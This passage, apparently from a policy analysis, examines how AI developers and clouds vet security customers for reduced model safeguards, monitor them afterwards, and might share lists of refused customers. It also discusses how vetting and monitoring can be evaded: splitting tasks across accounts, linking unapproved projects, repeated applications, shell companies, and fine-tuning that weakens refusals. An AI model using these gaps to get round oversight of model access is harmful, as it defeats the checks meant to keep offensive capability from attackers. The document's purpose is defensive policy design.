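| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
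| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, business details, description of the work | The same, plus proof of security expertise | Also authority to test such systems, and what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

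Suppose a firm in Antwerp has eight employees who break into clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. It uses Claude through the Google Cloud Agent Platform and wants Red Team Access. It would go through these steps:

1. The firm opens a free Anthropic account and signs in to Anthropic's verification portal.
2. It enters the ID of its Google Cloud project and runs a command from the portal, which proves that it controls the project. An AWS customer creates a special role in its account instead, and an Azure customer runs similar commands.
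3. It gives its legal name, address and registration number. The employee who applies needs a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie.
4. It describes its work and supplies evidence. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services and employs two testers with recognised certificates. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
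5. It attests that it meets Anthropic's security rules, which include background checks and company-controlled devices.
6. If Anthropic approves the firm, an administrator switches on the tier for the linked project.

The firm can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google projects and add one later without a new application. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it receives that access while Anthropic considers the rest.

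These checks go much further than the form for ordinary Claude use on Bedrock. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. None of its published questions covers who owns the applicant, though in some countries it could look that up with a registration number.

Membership covers only the Antwerp firm's work on its own systems. To test clients' networks with Claude, the firm needs a second approval as a managed service, meaning its staff use the model and clients receive only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for products that let users prompt the model themselves.

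The firm can apply again seven days after Anthropic refuses it. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed possible reasons for refusal, including that the applicant's main business wasn't defence against attacks, that Anthropic couldn't confirm its identity, and that someone could legally compel it to give up its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

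### Which channels accept the decision

In July, Anthropic's decision applied on its own service, on Microsoft Foundry and on some third-party products. By December it applied almost everywhere:

| Channel | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Available | Available |
| Microsoft Foundry | Available | Available |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Not available | Available, with data sharing |
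| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | Only with a data-retention exemption |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Not listed | Available |
| Claude Platform on Google Cloud | Not listed | Available |
| Third-party products built on Claude | Some | Lower two tiers, on products that take part |

Google was still outside the programme in August, according to an older copy of Google Cloud's monitoring rules. During those months, an Anthropic-approved security team working on Google Cloud or Bedrock had to accept the ordinary refusals or move its work elsewhere.

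That failure was inconvenient but fairly safe. With ordinary vetting, a refused applicant can get access through a channel that ignores the developer's decision. In this system, every account keeps the ordinary safeguards until Anthropic's approval reaches it. Anthropic doesn't need to send a reseller the names of refused applicants, because the reseller only needs to know which accounts have been approved.

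Anthropic has also tied its approval more closely to the customer's cloud account. In July, Foundry customers gave the IDs of their Azure subscriptions on a form. Now they have to prove that they control the subscriptions, which should prevent mistakes and stop applicants from naming accounts they can't administer.

The proof shows only that someone with administrative rights cooperated, not that the account belongs to the approved company. The Antwerp firm could link an unapproved friend's project if the friend ran the command. This would break the programme's rules, and Anthropic might notice it from other information about the project, but not from the command alone.

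### Monitoring after approval

Unless they have an exemption, members must also accept monitoring, which normally means that Anthropic or the cloud company keeps their requests and Claude's answers for a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, explains that sophisticated attackers can split a job into many tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. Software that checks each exchange and then discards it can miss this pattern, as well as a thief who uses an honest customer's credentials.

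Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the company's retention rules to its most capable models wherever customers use them, including on other companies' clouds. But the clouds do the monitoring in different ways.

Google's strictest monitoring doesn't cover ordinary use of Claude Opus on Google Cloud. Once a customer turns on the programme, Google Cloud keeps logs of every request and answer for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer can use software to check the logs for abuse.

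The customer has to agree to this twice. First, someone with authority to bind the company accepts Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for the project. Then an administrator turns on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location the project uses. The May 2026 version of the addendum allows Google to store the material outside the customer's account for up to 60 days, although Google describes its practice as 30 days, and to have staff read it when necessary.

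The addendum also requires companies that resell Google Cloud to include equivalent terms in their contracts with customers who don't contract with Google directly, and to give Google the right to enforce those terms. Google can therefore act against a reseller's customer itself, whereas OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft to act against the firm on Azure.

Bedrock remains an exception because, according to Anthropic, it doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. AWS's *Data retention* seems to conflict with this, since it describes AWS staff reviewing traffic to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Both companies may be right, because Anthropic's programme covers the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, while AWS currently requires human review only for Fable.

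For now, Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention. Oddly, this means an exempt bank could get reduced safeguards even though nobody keeps its requests, while the Antwerp firm couldn't get them on Bedrock because nobody would review its flagged requests. This makes sense only if Anthropic trusts the bank enough to do without the monitoring. AWS decides on exemptions for each account and model in coordination with the developer, so the bank has at least passed another check.

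Bedrock briefly worked more like Google Cloud, when AWS required Claude Fable 5 customers to choose a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ reported that Anthropic had signalled this would become normal for its frontier models. AWS still accepts the setting but no longer shares any content when customers choose it.

Anthropic wants to replace the exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the records in storage the customer controls. Anthropic's software would scan them and send warnings to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. This should help a bank catch a thief using its credentials. It would do much less against a customer that is itself the attacker, since the attacker would receive the warning.

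Anthropic planned to make the new system broadly available in autumn 2026, but in early December its instructions still listed the system as upcoming. AWS has said the zero-retention arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on 31 December, so the rules on Bedrock may soon change again.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red, which normally admits only organisations, adds models that OpenAI trained for security work. OpenAI says reviewers may ask about an applicant's organisation, its security capabilities and the work it plans to do. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must also protect their accounts with a physical security key.

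The programme has covered Bedrock since 11 August, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). AWS's description of GPT-5.6 Cyber says that customers must first enrol with OpenAI and then request access through their AWS account team. AWS doesn't say whether it also vets customers itself.

The contracts follow the same division. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language application page with legal terms in English, places Bedrock customers under a separate agreement for OpenAI's models on Bedrock. These customers still need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can suspend their access to the programme at its sole discretion, without a refund. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply to the programme's terms.

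Members get less access on Bedrock than on OpenAI's own service. OpenAI lists one Bedrock model for each tier, GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red. On OpenAI's own service, Blue members can also use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals, and Red members can seek separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also sees less of what Bedrock customers do, because AWS keeps only flagged traffic and doesn't share it with the models' developers.

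OpenAI's single check for security work currently covers two channels. Azure appears to be outside the programme. When asked in November about Bedrock, Azure and other clouds, OpenAI named only Bedrock. Google Cloud's monitoring rules now list OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, so Google apparently also resells OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't mention Daybreak there either.

Google's Fairwind Program is simpler because Google both develops the models and sells them through its own cloud. An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks the applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Only internal security teams may use the restricted models, and members can't share or resell them.

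Google launched the programme in September with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). In November, Google Cloud used the same allowlist to restrict access to cyber versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon.

In one respect, Google monitors its own cyber models less strictly than it monitors Claude. For the cyber version of Gemini 4 Argon, it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment, and by default its staff don't review the logs of customers with a negotiated master agreement. The same customer would have to accept logging outside its account and possible human review to use Claude under Anthropic's programme. Anthropic's stricter requirements may explain part of the difference.

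Central approval is harder to maintain when members build the model into services for other people. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from doing this, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate programme that lets approved partners use the models in security products and managed services. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 major security vendors in August. Unless OpenAI approves each partner's customers, the partners decide whom to serve, and their standards may differ.

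### What a single gate changes

In the earlier calculation, four channels each wrongly admitted 10% of malicious applicants. If their errors were independent, at least one channel admitted 34% of those who tried all four. If all four channels follow one decision by the developer, and the developer also wrongly admits 10% of malicious applicants, the share who get in falls to 10%.

A reseller can still add its own check. Suppose the developer wrongly admits a share *d* of malicious applicants, and channel *i* then wrongly admits a share *m_i* of those. If the channels' errors are independent, the chance of getting in somewhere is

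P = *d* × (1 − ∏(1 − *m_i*))

If one reseller accepts everyone the developer has approved, so that its *m_i* is 1, P rises to *d* but can't go higher. A lax reseller is therefore much less dangerous than when each channel decided alone, and a developer that improves its vetting gets the full benefit in every channel.

Repeated applications could undo this improvement. If Anthropic takes two days to refuse each application for Defense Access, and the applicant reapplies seven days after each refusal, the applicant can get four decisions in 29 days. If Anthropic judged each application independently, with a 10% chance of a mistake each time, a malicious applicant would again have a 34% chance of approval. Anthropic should do better than this, because it receives all four applications and can compare them. It doesn't say whether it compares applications or limits the number of attempts.

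A customer might also apply from another account. Anthropic ties approval to an organisation in its system, and one company can have several. A company's accounts for the Claude app and the API, for example, count as separate organisations. Tying approval to one organisation stops it from spreading to a subsidiary that Anthropic hasn't considered, but it also allows one company to receive different decisions. Anthropic would have to match the applications by registration number, or by the people behind them, to notice that it had already refused the company.

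An honest applicant who is wrongly refused gets no second opinion and is shut out of every channel until they can reapply. The developer can also make a mistake that affects many customers at once. OpenAI recently removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access.

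Anthropic lets refused applicants keep using its generally available models, and Google lets any cloud customer use its code-repair tool, CodeMender, with public models. This access is reasonable when the applicant merely lacked a certificate. But if Anthropic refused an applicant because it suspected a crime, the applicant could still use Claude on Bedrock with the ordinary safeguards unless Anthropic or AWS took separate action. AWS would not learn of the refusal, since Anthropic only has to tell it about approvals.

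The same design gives developers more power over their resellers' customers. A company that chose Bedrock because it didn't want to deal with Anthropic has to open an Anthropic account and hand over its business details to apply. Anthropic also sells Claude directly, so AWS may not want to introduce its customers to a competitor. Anthropic works with the US government to review each application for Specialized Access. American officials could therefore have a say in whether a European grid operator with an Amazon contract can use Claude to test its own network.

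A single check also applies the developer's policy choices to every channel, along with its judgements about individual customers. If Microsoft had needed OpenAI's approval in 2024, its customers in Hong Kong would probably have lost access to OpenAI's models. That would have been an improvement only if OpenAI's rule was a good one.

### If the same design governed fine-tuning

None of these programmes covers fine-tuning, so what follows is analysis of how the design might work there. A customer would apply to the developer and link its cloud account, and the reseller would accept tuning jobs only from approved accounts. This would have prevented the firm in the hospital example from taking its training file from OpenAI to Foundry, but it would also block an honest applicant whose passport OpenAI had failed to read.

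The main new problem would be the customer's tuned model. If Anthropic withdraws a security firm's membership, it can restore the ordinary safeguards by changing a setting, but a tuned model would stay in the customer's cloud account with its changes intact. If OpenAI discovered after a month that an approved customer was a front company, withdrawing its approval would prevent new tuning jobs but leave the finished model running. Permission to tune a model can end before permission to use the tuned version. When Claude 3 Haiku was retired, customers could use their tuned versions for six months after AWS stopped new tuning jobs.

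The developer would therefore need to approve the use of a tuned model as well as its training, and the reseller would have to switch the model off if the developer withdrew approval. This is technically possible for a closed model, because the parameters stay on the seller's servers. But a mistaken withdrawal would then do more harm. The model that sorts accident claims for the company in Ghent, for example, could stop without warning. Except in urgent cases, the company should get notice and a chance to appeal.

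Linked accounts would also help when a customer copies a tuned model between Azure subscriptions, since Microsoft could require OpenAI's approval of both subscriptions before allowing the copy.

Approval could not replace job screening. Anthropic's programme relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards and keeps those for biology and other subjects, but the effects of fine-tuning are harder to limit to one subject. A security firm that trains a model on exploits might unintentionally weaken the model's refusals on biological weapons too. The developer would want to test the finished model for this, but it has no access to customers' tuned models on Bedrock. AWS could run the developer's tests itself and report only whether the model passed.

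On the other hand, knowing the customer could make job screening more sensible. Microsoft's screening rejected Ayala's training data for violent content even though Microsoft had approved the organisation to modify its filters. Under a tiered programme, the reseller could accept such material from a customer approved for a stated purpose, while keeping the other limits. The Ghent company might need only an identity and business check to tune a model on ordinary claims, but a higher tier if the claims contained many descriptions of injuries.

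The monitoring rules would need to change too. A 30-day log may be enough to investigate a series of requests, but a customer can use a tuned model for months. By the time someone noticed harm, the training file might be gone. The reseller could keep the file, or at least a detailed record of the screening results, as long as the model remained in use. Customers with medical or legal data would object, so the record might have to stay in storage they control, where a dishonest customer could tamper with it.

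For now, the design would affect few fine-tuning customers, because the overlap between OpenAI's tuning service and Foundry's ends in January 2027. It would matter more if developers began offering tuning for their newest models through several clouds.

Google may have a related problem even with one channel. It reserves Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for members of Fairwind but lets customers in general tune the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash. An applicant refused by Fairwind could try to tune the ordinary model on security material. The result might be much weaker than Google's own version, and Google may screen out that material. But if the tuning proved effective, Google would have to apply Fairwind's decisions to such tuning as well.

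## Whether channels could share a list of refused customers

A developer's check covers only that developer's models. If OpenAI had refused the hospital's attackers in every channel that sells GPT-4.1, they could still have asked Google to let them tune Gemini, and Google wouldn't have known what OpenAI had found. With a shared denial list, each channel would record the customers it had refused or banned, and would check new applicants against the other channels' records before accepting them.

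No AI developer or reseller has publicly described running a shared list of refused customers. But card companies, banks and governments have run similar lists for decades, so it is fairly clear how one would work and what would go wrong.

### What an entry would contain

The channels would first have to decide which refusals to record. Recording all of them would be easiest, but many would give another channel little useful information about the applicant. For example, a seller may turn a customer away over a blurred document, a lack of usage history or a location in Hong Kong.

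Each entry therefore needs an expiry date and a reason, preferably a standard code such as "identity not confirmed", "forged document" or "banned for fraud". Anthropic lets refused applicants to its security programme reapply after seven days, so a refusal can be out of date within weeks. A channel that reverses a refusal should have to remove its entry.

Another channel also has to be able to recognise the customer:

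| Identifier | What a match suggests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration number | The same legal entity | A new company is cheap to form |
| Owner's or director's name and date of birth | The same person behind another company | Stand-in directors; people who share a name |
| Payment card or bank account | The same payer | Stolen or prepaid cards |
| Cloud account number | The same account | Each cloud issues its own numbers |

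After OpenAI's refusal, the director in the hospital example could have formed a new company with a new name, number and card. Only the director's own details would have linked the two companies, so a channel that didn't ask who ran the new one couldn't have matched it to the entry on the shared list.

### How a channel would look someone up

The simplest method is to send every channel the full list in plain text. Staff can then spot a misspelt name or an address written two ways. But each company would also see which customers had applied to its competitors, and a leak would expose every firm on the list, including those refused by mistake.

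The channels could share hashes instead. A hash function turns a piece of text into a fixed-length code that is impractical to reverse directly. Two channels that hash the same registration number get the same code, so they can compare codes without exchanging the numbers. Hashing protects company numbers poorly, because there aren't many of them. A Belgian company number has ten digits, but the first is 0 or 1 and the last two are check digits, which leaves at most 20 million possibilities. Anyone with the list could hash them all on an ordinary computer in under a minute and find out which ones are on it.

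Private set intersection is a better method because it lets two companies find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. One version works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose OpenAI has refused a firm whose registration number converts to 5. Microsoft has two applicants, the same firm (5) and the software company in Ghent (8). OpenAI chooses 3 as its secret power and Microsoft chooses 7. Both keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23.

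1. OpenAI raises 5 to the power 3 and sends Microsoft the remainder, 10.
2. Microsoft raises its applicants' numbers to the power 7 and sends OpenAI the remainders, 17 and 12.
3. OpenAI raises those to the power 3 and returns the remainders in the same order, 14 and 3.
4. Microsoft raises the 10 from the first step to the power 7 and gets 14.

The two 14s match, so Microsoft learns that its first applicant is one OpenAI refused. OpenAI has seen only 17 and 12, so it doesn't learn who applied to Microsoft. With numbers this small, either company could work out the other's secret, but real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

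Both hashing and private set intersection need exact matches. "Jansen Security BV" and "Jansen Security B.V." produce unrelated codes, so the channels would have to agree on how to write names, or rely on registration numbers. A channel could also look up companies that had never applied to it, so the organisation running the system would need to limit the number of searches and check that each one concerned a real applicant.

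### What happens after a match

A shared list could be binding, so that a match means refusal, or advisory, so that a match leads someone to look more closely, perhaps after asking the other channel for its evidence. The consequence could also depend on the product. After a match, a firm might still be allowed to use a model with its ordinary safeguards but need a review before fine-tuning one.

Sellers can apply a binding list quickly and at little cost, but they repeat every mistake in it. Checking the entries on an advisory list takes staff time, which may not be worthwhile for a small customer. If the Ghent company would spend $50 a month, a seller has little reason to pay someone for an hour to find out why OpenAI refused it. An advisory list can therefore become binding in practice for the customers least able to object.

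A developer can't use either kind of list to identify a customer hidden behind a reseller or another company's product. If a banned firm reaches Claude through OpenRouter, Anthropic looks up OpenRouter and finds nothing wrong. Listing OpenRouter for one user's misuse would cut off all its other users.

Google's safety identifier, the anonymised label for each user, deals with part of this problem. Google Cloud offers it for Gemini and its video model, Veo. But because each company creates its own labels, Google can't follow a banned user from one company's product to another's. It could if companies derived the label from a verified registration number with a shared secret formula, though the label would then be less anonymous. A grey-market seller that deliberately mixes its customers' requests could still attach whatever labels it liked.

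### Lists that every American seller already consults

Governments already run denial lists. Every American channel must follow the Treasury's sanctions list and its 50% ownership rule. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods, software and technology.

The Entity List historically didn't cover a listed company's subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which handles export controls, published a rule that would have extended the restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. If one listed company owned 30% of a Singapore firm and another owned 25%, the rule would have added the two stakes together and covered the firm.

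The department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, according to the law firm Fenwick, the department's restrictions apply only to the listed entities and addresses. The list therefore doesn't cover the Singapore firm for now, though Anthropic's own ownership rule might exclude it.

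It is also unclear how far the Entity List restricts the use of a model. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated the use of software on an American server as an export. But in June 2026 the government used export controls to stop foreigners using two Claude models, so a cautious seller would probably refuse a listed company anyway. Some other government lists are only warnings. For example, OpenAI and Google legally supply subsidiaries of companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list.

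One clear advantage of government lists over a private list is that a company can find out it is listed and ask to be removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that a request for removal from the Entity List takes 15 hours to prepare. Removal is harder than listing, though, because a committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove it.

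These lists wouldn't have helped Microsoft with the hospital's attackers. Governments list people and organisations for security or foreign policy reasons, often after long investigations, so a small firm whose director once committed fraud is unlikely to appear on them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The most obvious organization to keep an AI industry list is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, so its members run all the main channels compared here. In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement to voluntarily share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in model capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

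The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, gives examples of the threat information members may share, including "potential threat actors", methods of attack and cyber-threat indicators, which are technical traces such as an attacker's internet address. It says members have successfully shared the kinds of information it covers, but it doesn't mention customers' names or refused applicants.

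Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that by April the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to distill their models in violation of their terms of service.

That cooperation seems to have been quite limited. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it, because of concerns about antitrust (competition) law. In written testimony from June, Meserole (2026) describes the Forum's private channel as covering capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence.

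There is no public evidence that the companies tell each other which customers they have refused. A "threat actor" could be a named company, so if Anthropic told the others that it suspected Alibaba, it would in effect be naming a customer. But an agreement to refuse named customers would be a way of countering distillation, and according to Meserole, members had not yet discussed how to counter it.

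Channels could share a good deal of useful information without naming customers. *Just Security* cites a think tank's suggestions for what to share, including account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts. If hundreds of the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba had used the same few internet addresses, Anthropic could share those addresses with OpenAI. OpenAI could then search its own traffic for them and find accounts to investigate without being told who Anthropic's customers were.

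The Forum also doesn't include SpaceX's AI division or any start-ups or smaller companies, according to Just Security. The Forum plans to try sharing information with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers.

### Two working lists outside AI

Merchants take card payments through a bank or payment company known as an acquirer. Mastercard runs a list, called MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped for reasons set out in its rules. Acquirers must search MATCH before accepting a merchant. An acquirer that drops a merchant for one of the listed reasons must add it to MATCH within five days.

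Some of these reasons are serious crimes, such as money laundering, while others are less sinister, such as insolvency or poor data security. A merchant can also be listed for too many chargebacks, which are payments returned to customers after a dispute. The chargebacks must exceed 1% of the merchant's Mastercard sales in a month and total at least $5,000. A furniture shop with 1,000 Mastercard sales in a month could meet this threshold with chargebacks on 11 sofas, even if a courier had lost them.

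Entries stay on MATCH for five years. The system searches company and owner details and finds names that sound alike as well as exact matches. Mastercard leaves the decision about a match to the acquirer, but many acquirers refuse any listed merchant. Mastercard doesn't check whether entries are accurate. To be removed early, a merchant generally has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to admit a mistake or to confirm that the merchant has fixed a data-security failure. Merchants complain that they learn of a listing only when the next acquirer turns them down, and that they then have to seek a correction from the company they are in dispute with.

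Fraudulent merchants have found ways round these checks. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Apex Capital Group, which sold "free trials" online, of using dozens of shell companies and stand-in owners to get accounts for taking card payments. Refused customers could get round a denial list of company names in the same way.

Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a database where several hundred banks, insurers and other organisations report fraud. Its members recorded more than 421,000 cases in 2024. Cifas sets a higher standard for entries than MATCH does. A member needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, and evidence clear enough to report to the police. Normally the member must also have refused or withdrawn its product because of the fraud.

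A Cifas fraud entry can last six years. Cifas tells members not to refuse people automatically because of one, but people with an entry often find it very hard to open a bank account. They can ask Cifas for a copy of their data, complain to the organisation that made the entry, and then ask Cifas to review it. If that organisation is a financial firm, such as a bank, they can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to remove the entry.

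The ombudsman has done so in several cases about "money mules", people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Some of the customers were students who said they had lent their account to a friend. The bank could show that stolen money had passed through the account but not that the student had known about it. Such a mistake can leave someone without an ordinary bank account for six years, and probably only a small share of wrong entries reach an ombudsman.

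Both systems show that competitors can share the names of people they distrust. Mastercard can set rules for one through its contracts with acquirers, and Cifas can set rules for the other through its membership terms. No organisation has equivalent power across AI developers, though each developer could require its resellers by contract to use a list.

### How many honest firms a list would shut out

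Suppose 10,000 firms apply to a channel and 10 of them are malicious. If the channel misses 10% of the malicious firms and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones, it refuses 9 malicious firms and about 500 honest ones. About 98% of the names on a list of its refusals would then belong to honest firms.

Without a list, those 500 firms can apply elsewhere. If four channels make their mistakes independently, the chance that all four refuse an honest firm is

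0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

or one in 160,000. With a binding list the first refusal settles the matter, so the chance rises to one in 20.

The benefit is that fewer malicious firms get in. Without a list, 34% of them find a channel that accepts them. If nobody could evade the list, this would fall to 10%, the first channel's error rate. But some will come back with a new company and a new director. Suppose 30% of refused malicious applicants can return under an identity the list doesn't recognise, up to three times. Each extra attempt needs a refusal (probability 0.9) and then a new identity (0.3), so the chance of eventually getting in is

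0.1 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.27² + 0.27³) ≈ 0.14

or about 14%.

Of the 10 malicious firms, the list keeps out about two that would otherwise have got in. It also keeps out 500 honest firms, or roughly 240 for each malicious one. If a malicious customer would cause $20 million of damage, as assumed in the negligence example, the list is worthwhile only if exclusion costs an honest firm less than about $83,000. A company that has built its product on a model could easily lose more.

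The result depends heavily on how hard it is to return under a new identity. If every refused malicious applicant could return this way three times, 34% would get in, the same share as with no list. Honest firms that had been refused would still be shut out, since few of them would apply under a false name.

An advisory list does much better for honest firms. Suppose a listed applicant gets a closer review that misses only 3% of malicious firms but refuses 20% of honest ones, because reviewers are suspicious of anyone on the list. Between attempts, 30% of malicious applicants again find a new identity and face only the ordinary check. Each later attempt then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.051, and the overall chance is

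1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.051)³ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. An honest firm is shut out only if it fails the first check and then three reviews, which happens once in 2,500 cases. That is about four firms instead of 500.

These error rates are invented, and this works only if the review is good. Reviewers would see about 55 honest firms for every malicious one. After a few weeks, they might start approving everyone, or refuse everyone to save time.

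### Competition law

Because the channels compete with one another, an agreement among them not to deal with a customer could be an illegal group boycott. A refused company could sue in the United States for three times its losses.

Two old Supreme Court cases suggest that sharing a list of refused customers is legally safer if the companies don't also agree to refuse them. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had shared information about builders who ordered more cement than their contracts entitled them to. The Court allowed it, partly because the makers were protecting themselves from fraud and hadn't agreed on what to do with the information. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress makers had circulated the names of shops that sold copied designs and had agreed not to supply them. The Court ruled against the makers, and it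 made no difference whether copying was itself unlawful.

An advisory list is closer to the cement case, because each channel learns a fact and decides for itself, while a binding list of refused customers is closer to the dress makers' agreement. Later cases are more forgiving. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to automatically condemn a buying group for expelling a member, because nobody had shown that the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed. But four channels that sell most of the leading closed models might well control something their customers need.

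The risk to competition would also depend on why customers were listed. A list of people who forged passports would pose very little risk. Listing companies for distillation is riskier, because some of them are trying to build rival models. If an honest start-up were listed for training on a few thousand of Claude's answers, Anthropic's competitors could also stop selling to it, and all of these developers might welcome losing a potential rival.

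European courts would ask similar questions. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a shared register of borrowers on several conditions, including that the market was not highly concentrated and that lenders had equal access. The cloud market is fairly concentrated, so a European list might not meet the first condition. Small developers and resellers would also need access to the list on fair terms.

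Companies have good reason to be cautious while the law is unclear. In late 2024, the American competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In 2014, they had assured companies that antitrust law needn't prevent them from sharing genuine cybersecurity information, but they have issued no equivalent assurance for AI.

Some lawyers think antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can already legally work together on safety in several ways. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Much of that debate concerns proposals to slow down new models together, which would restrict competition far more than warning each other about a customer's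 forged passport.

### American protection for sharing warnings

The main American protection for companies that share warnings may soon lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures, and shields them from some lawsuits for doing so. It also contains an antitrust exemption. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

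Renewing the law would help a denial list only a little. The law might protect OpenAI for telling Microsoft which internet address an attacker had used, but it also requires companies to remove personal information they know isn't directly related to a threat. A note that an applicant's director had once committed fraud probably wouldn't qualify.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain risks, including distillation by companies tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *Just Security*'s article supports the bill, and its writers advised the sponsors' offices on it.

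The bill might have allowed OpenAI to warn Microsoft about the hospital's attackers if OpenAI had evidence that they were planning an attack on that scale. The bill wouldn't cover ordinary fraud. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for a security purpose. The company receiving the information would need internal controls to limit other uses, such as marketing.

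The bill also states that its protection for information sharing doesn't permit "boycotting", so the protection could cover an advisory list but not one that companies must follow. A separate clause covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI if the companies notify the Justice Department first, and the boycott exclusion doesn't mention that clause. A lawyer could argue that the clause covers an agreement to refuse listed customers, because refusing them limits use. But the sponsors seem to have had delayed releases in mind, so relying on that argument would be risky.

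The bill isn't law. In September, Gold (2026) reported an effort to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence legislation (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Banks already have a closer model for a denial list. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, financial institutions that register with the Treasury can share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, including their names, and the law protects them from liability for doing so. AI developers and cloud companies can't register, but Congress could set up the same system for them.

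### Privacy, defamation and the right to an answer

European data protection law protects people, not companies, so it usually wouldn't apply to an entry with only a company's registration number. It would apply to an entry that named the company's director or was about a sole trader. Preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to use personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the regulation strictly limits private records of criminal offences. In the Netherlands, for example, companies generally need a licence from the data protection authority to share a blacklist that contains such records.

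Hashing doesn't remove these duties. If Microsoft can look up a director and find that OpenAI refused their company, it has learned something about that person, even if the list stores the name as a hash.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which involved a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score automatically can itself be such a decision if the lender draws heavily on the score. A list operator whose matches nearly always led to refusal could be in the same position. It might argue that it only reports matches and that the channels decide, but the court rejected a similar argument from the credit agency. An advisory list would therefore need reviewers who sometimes disagree with it.

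A channel that wrongly tells another that a company committed fraud could also be sued for defamation. American and English law give some protection to honest warnings between people with a shared interest in the subject, but the channel can lose that protection by acting maliciously or, in some places, carelessly.

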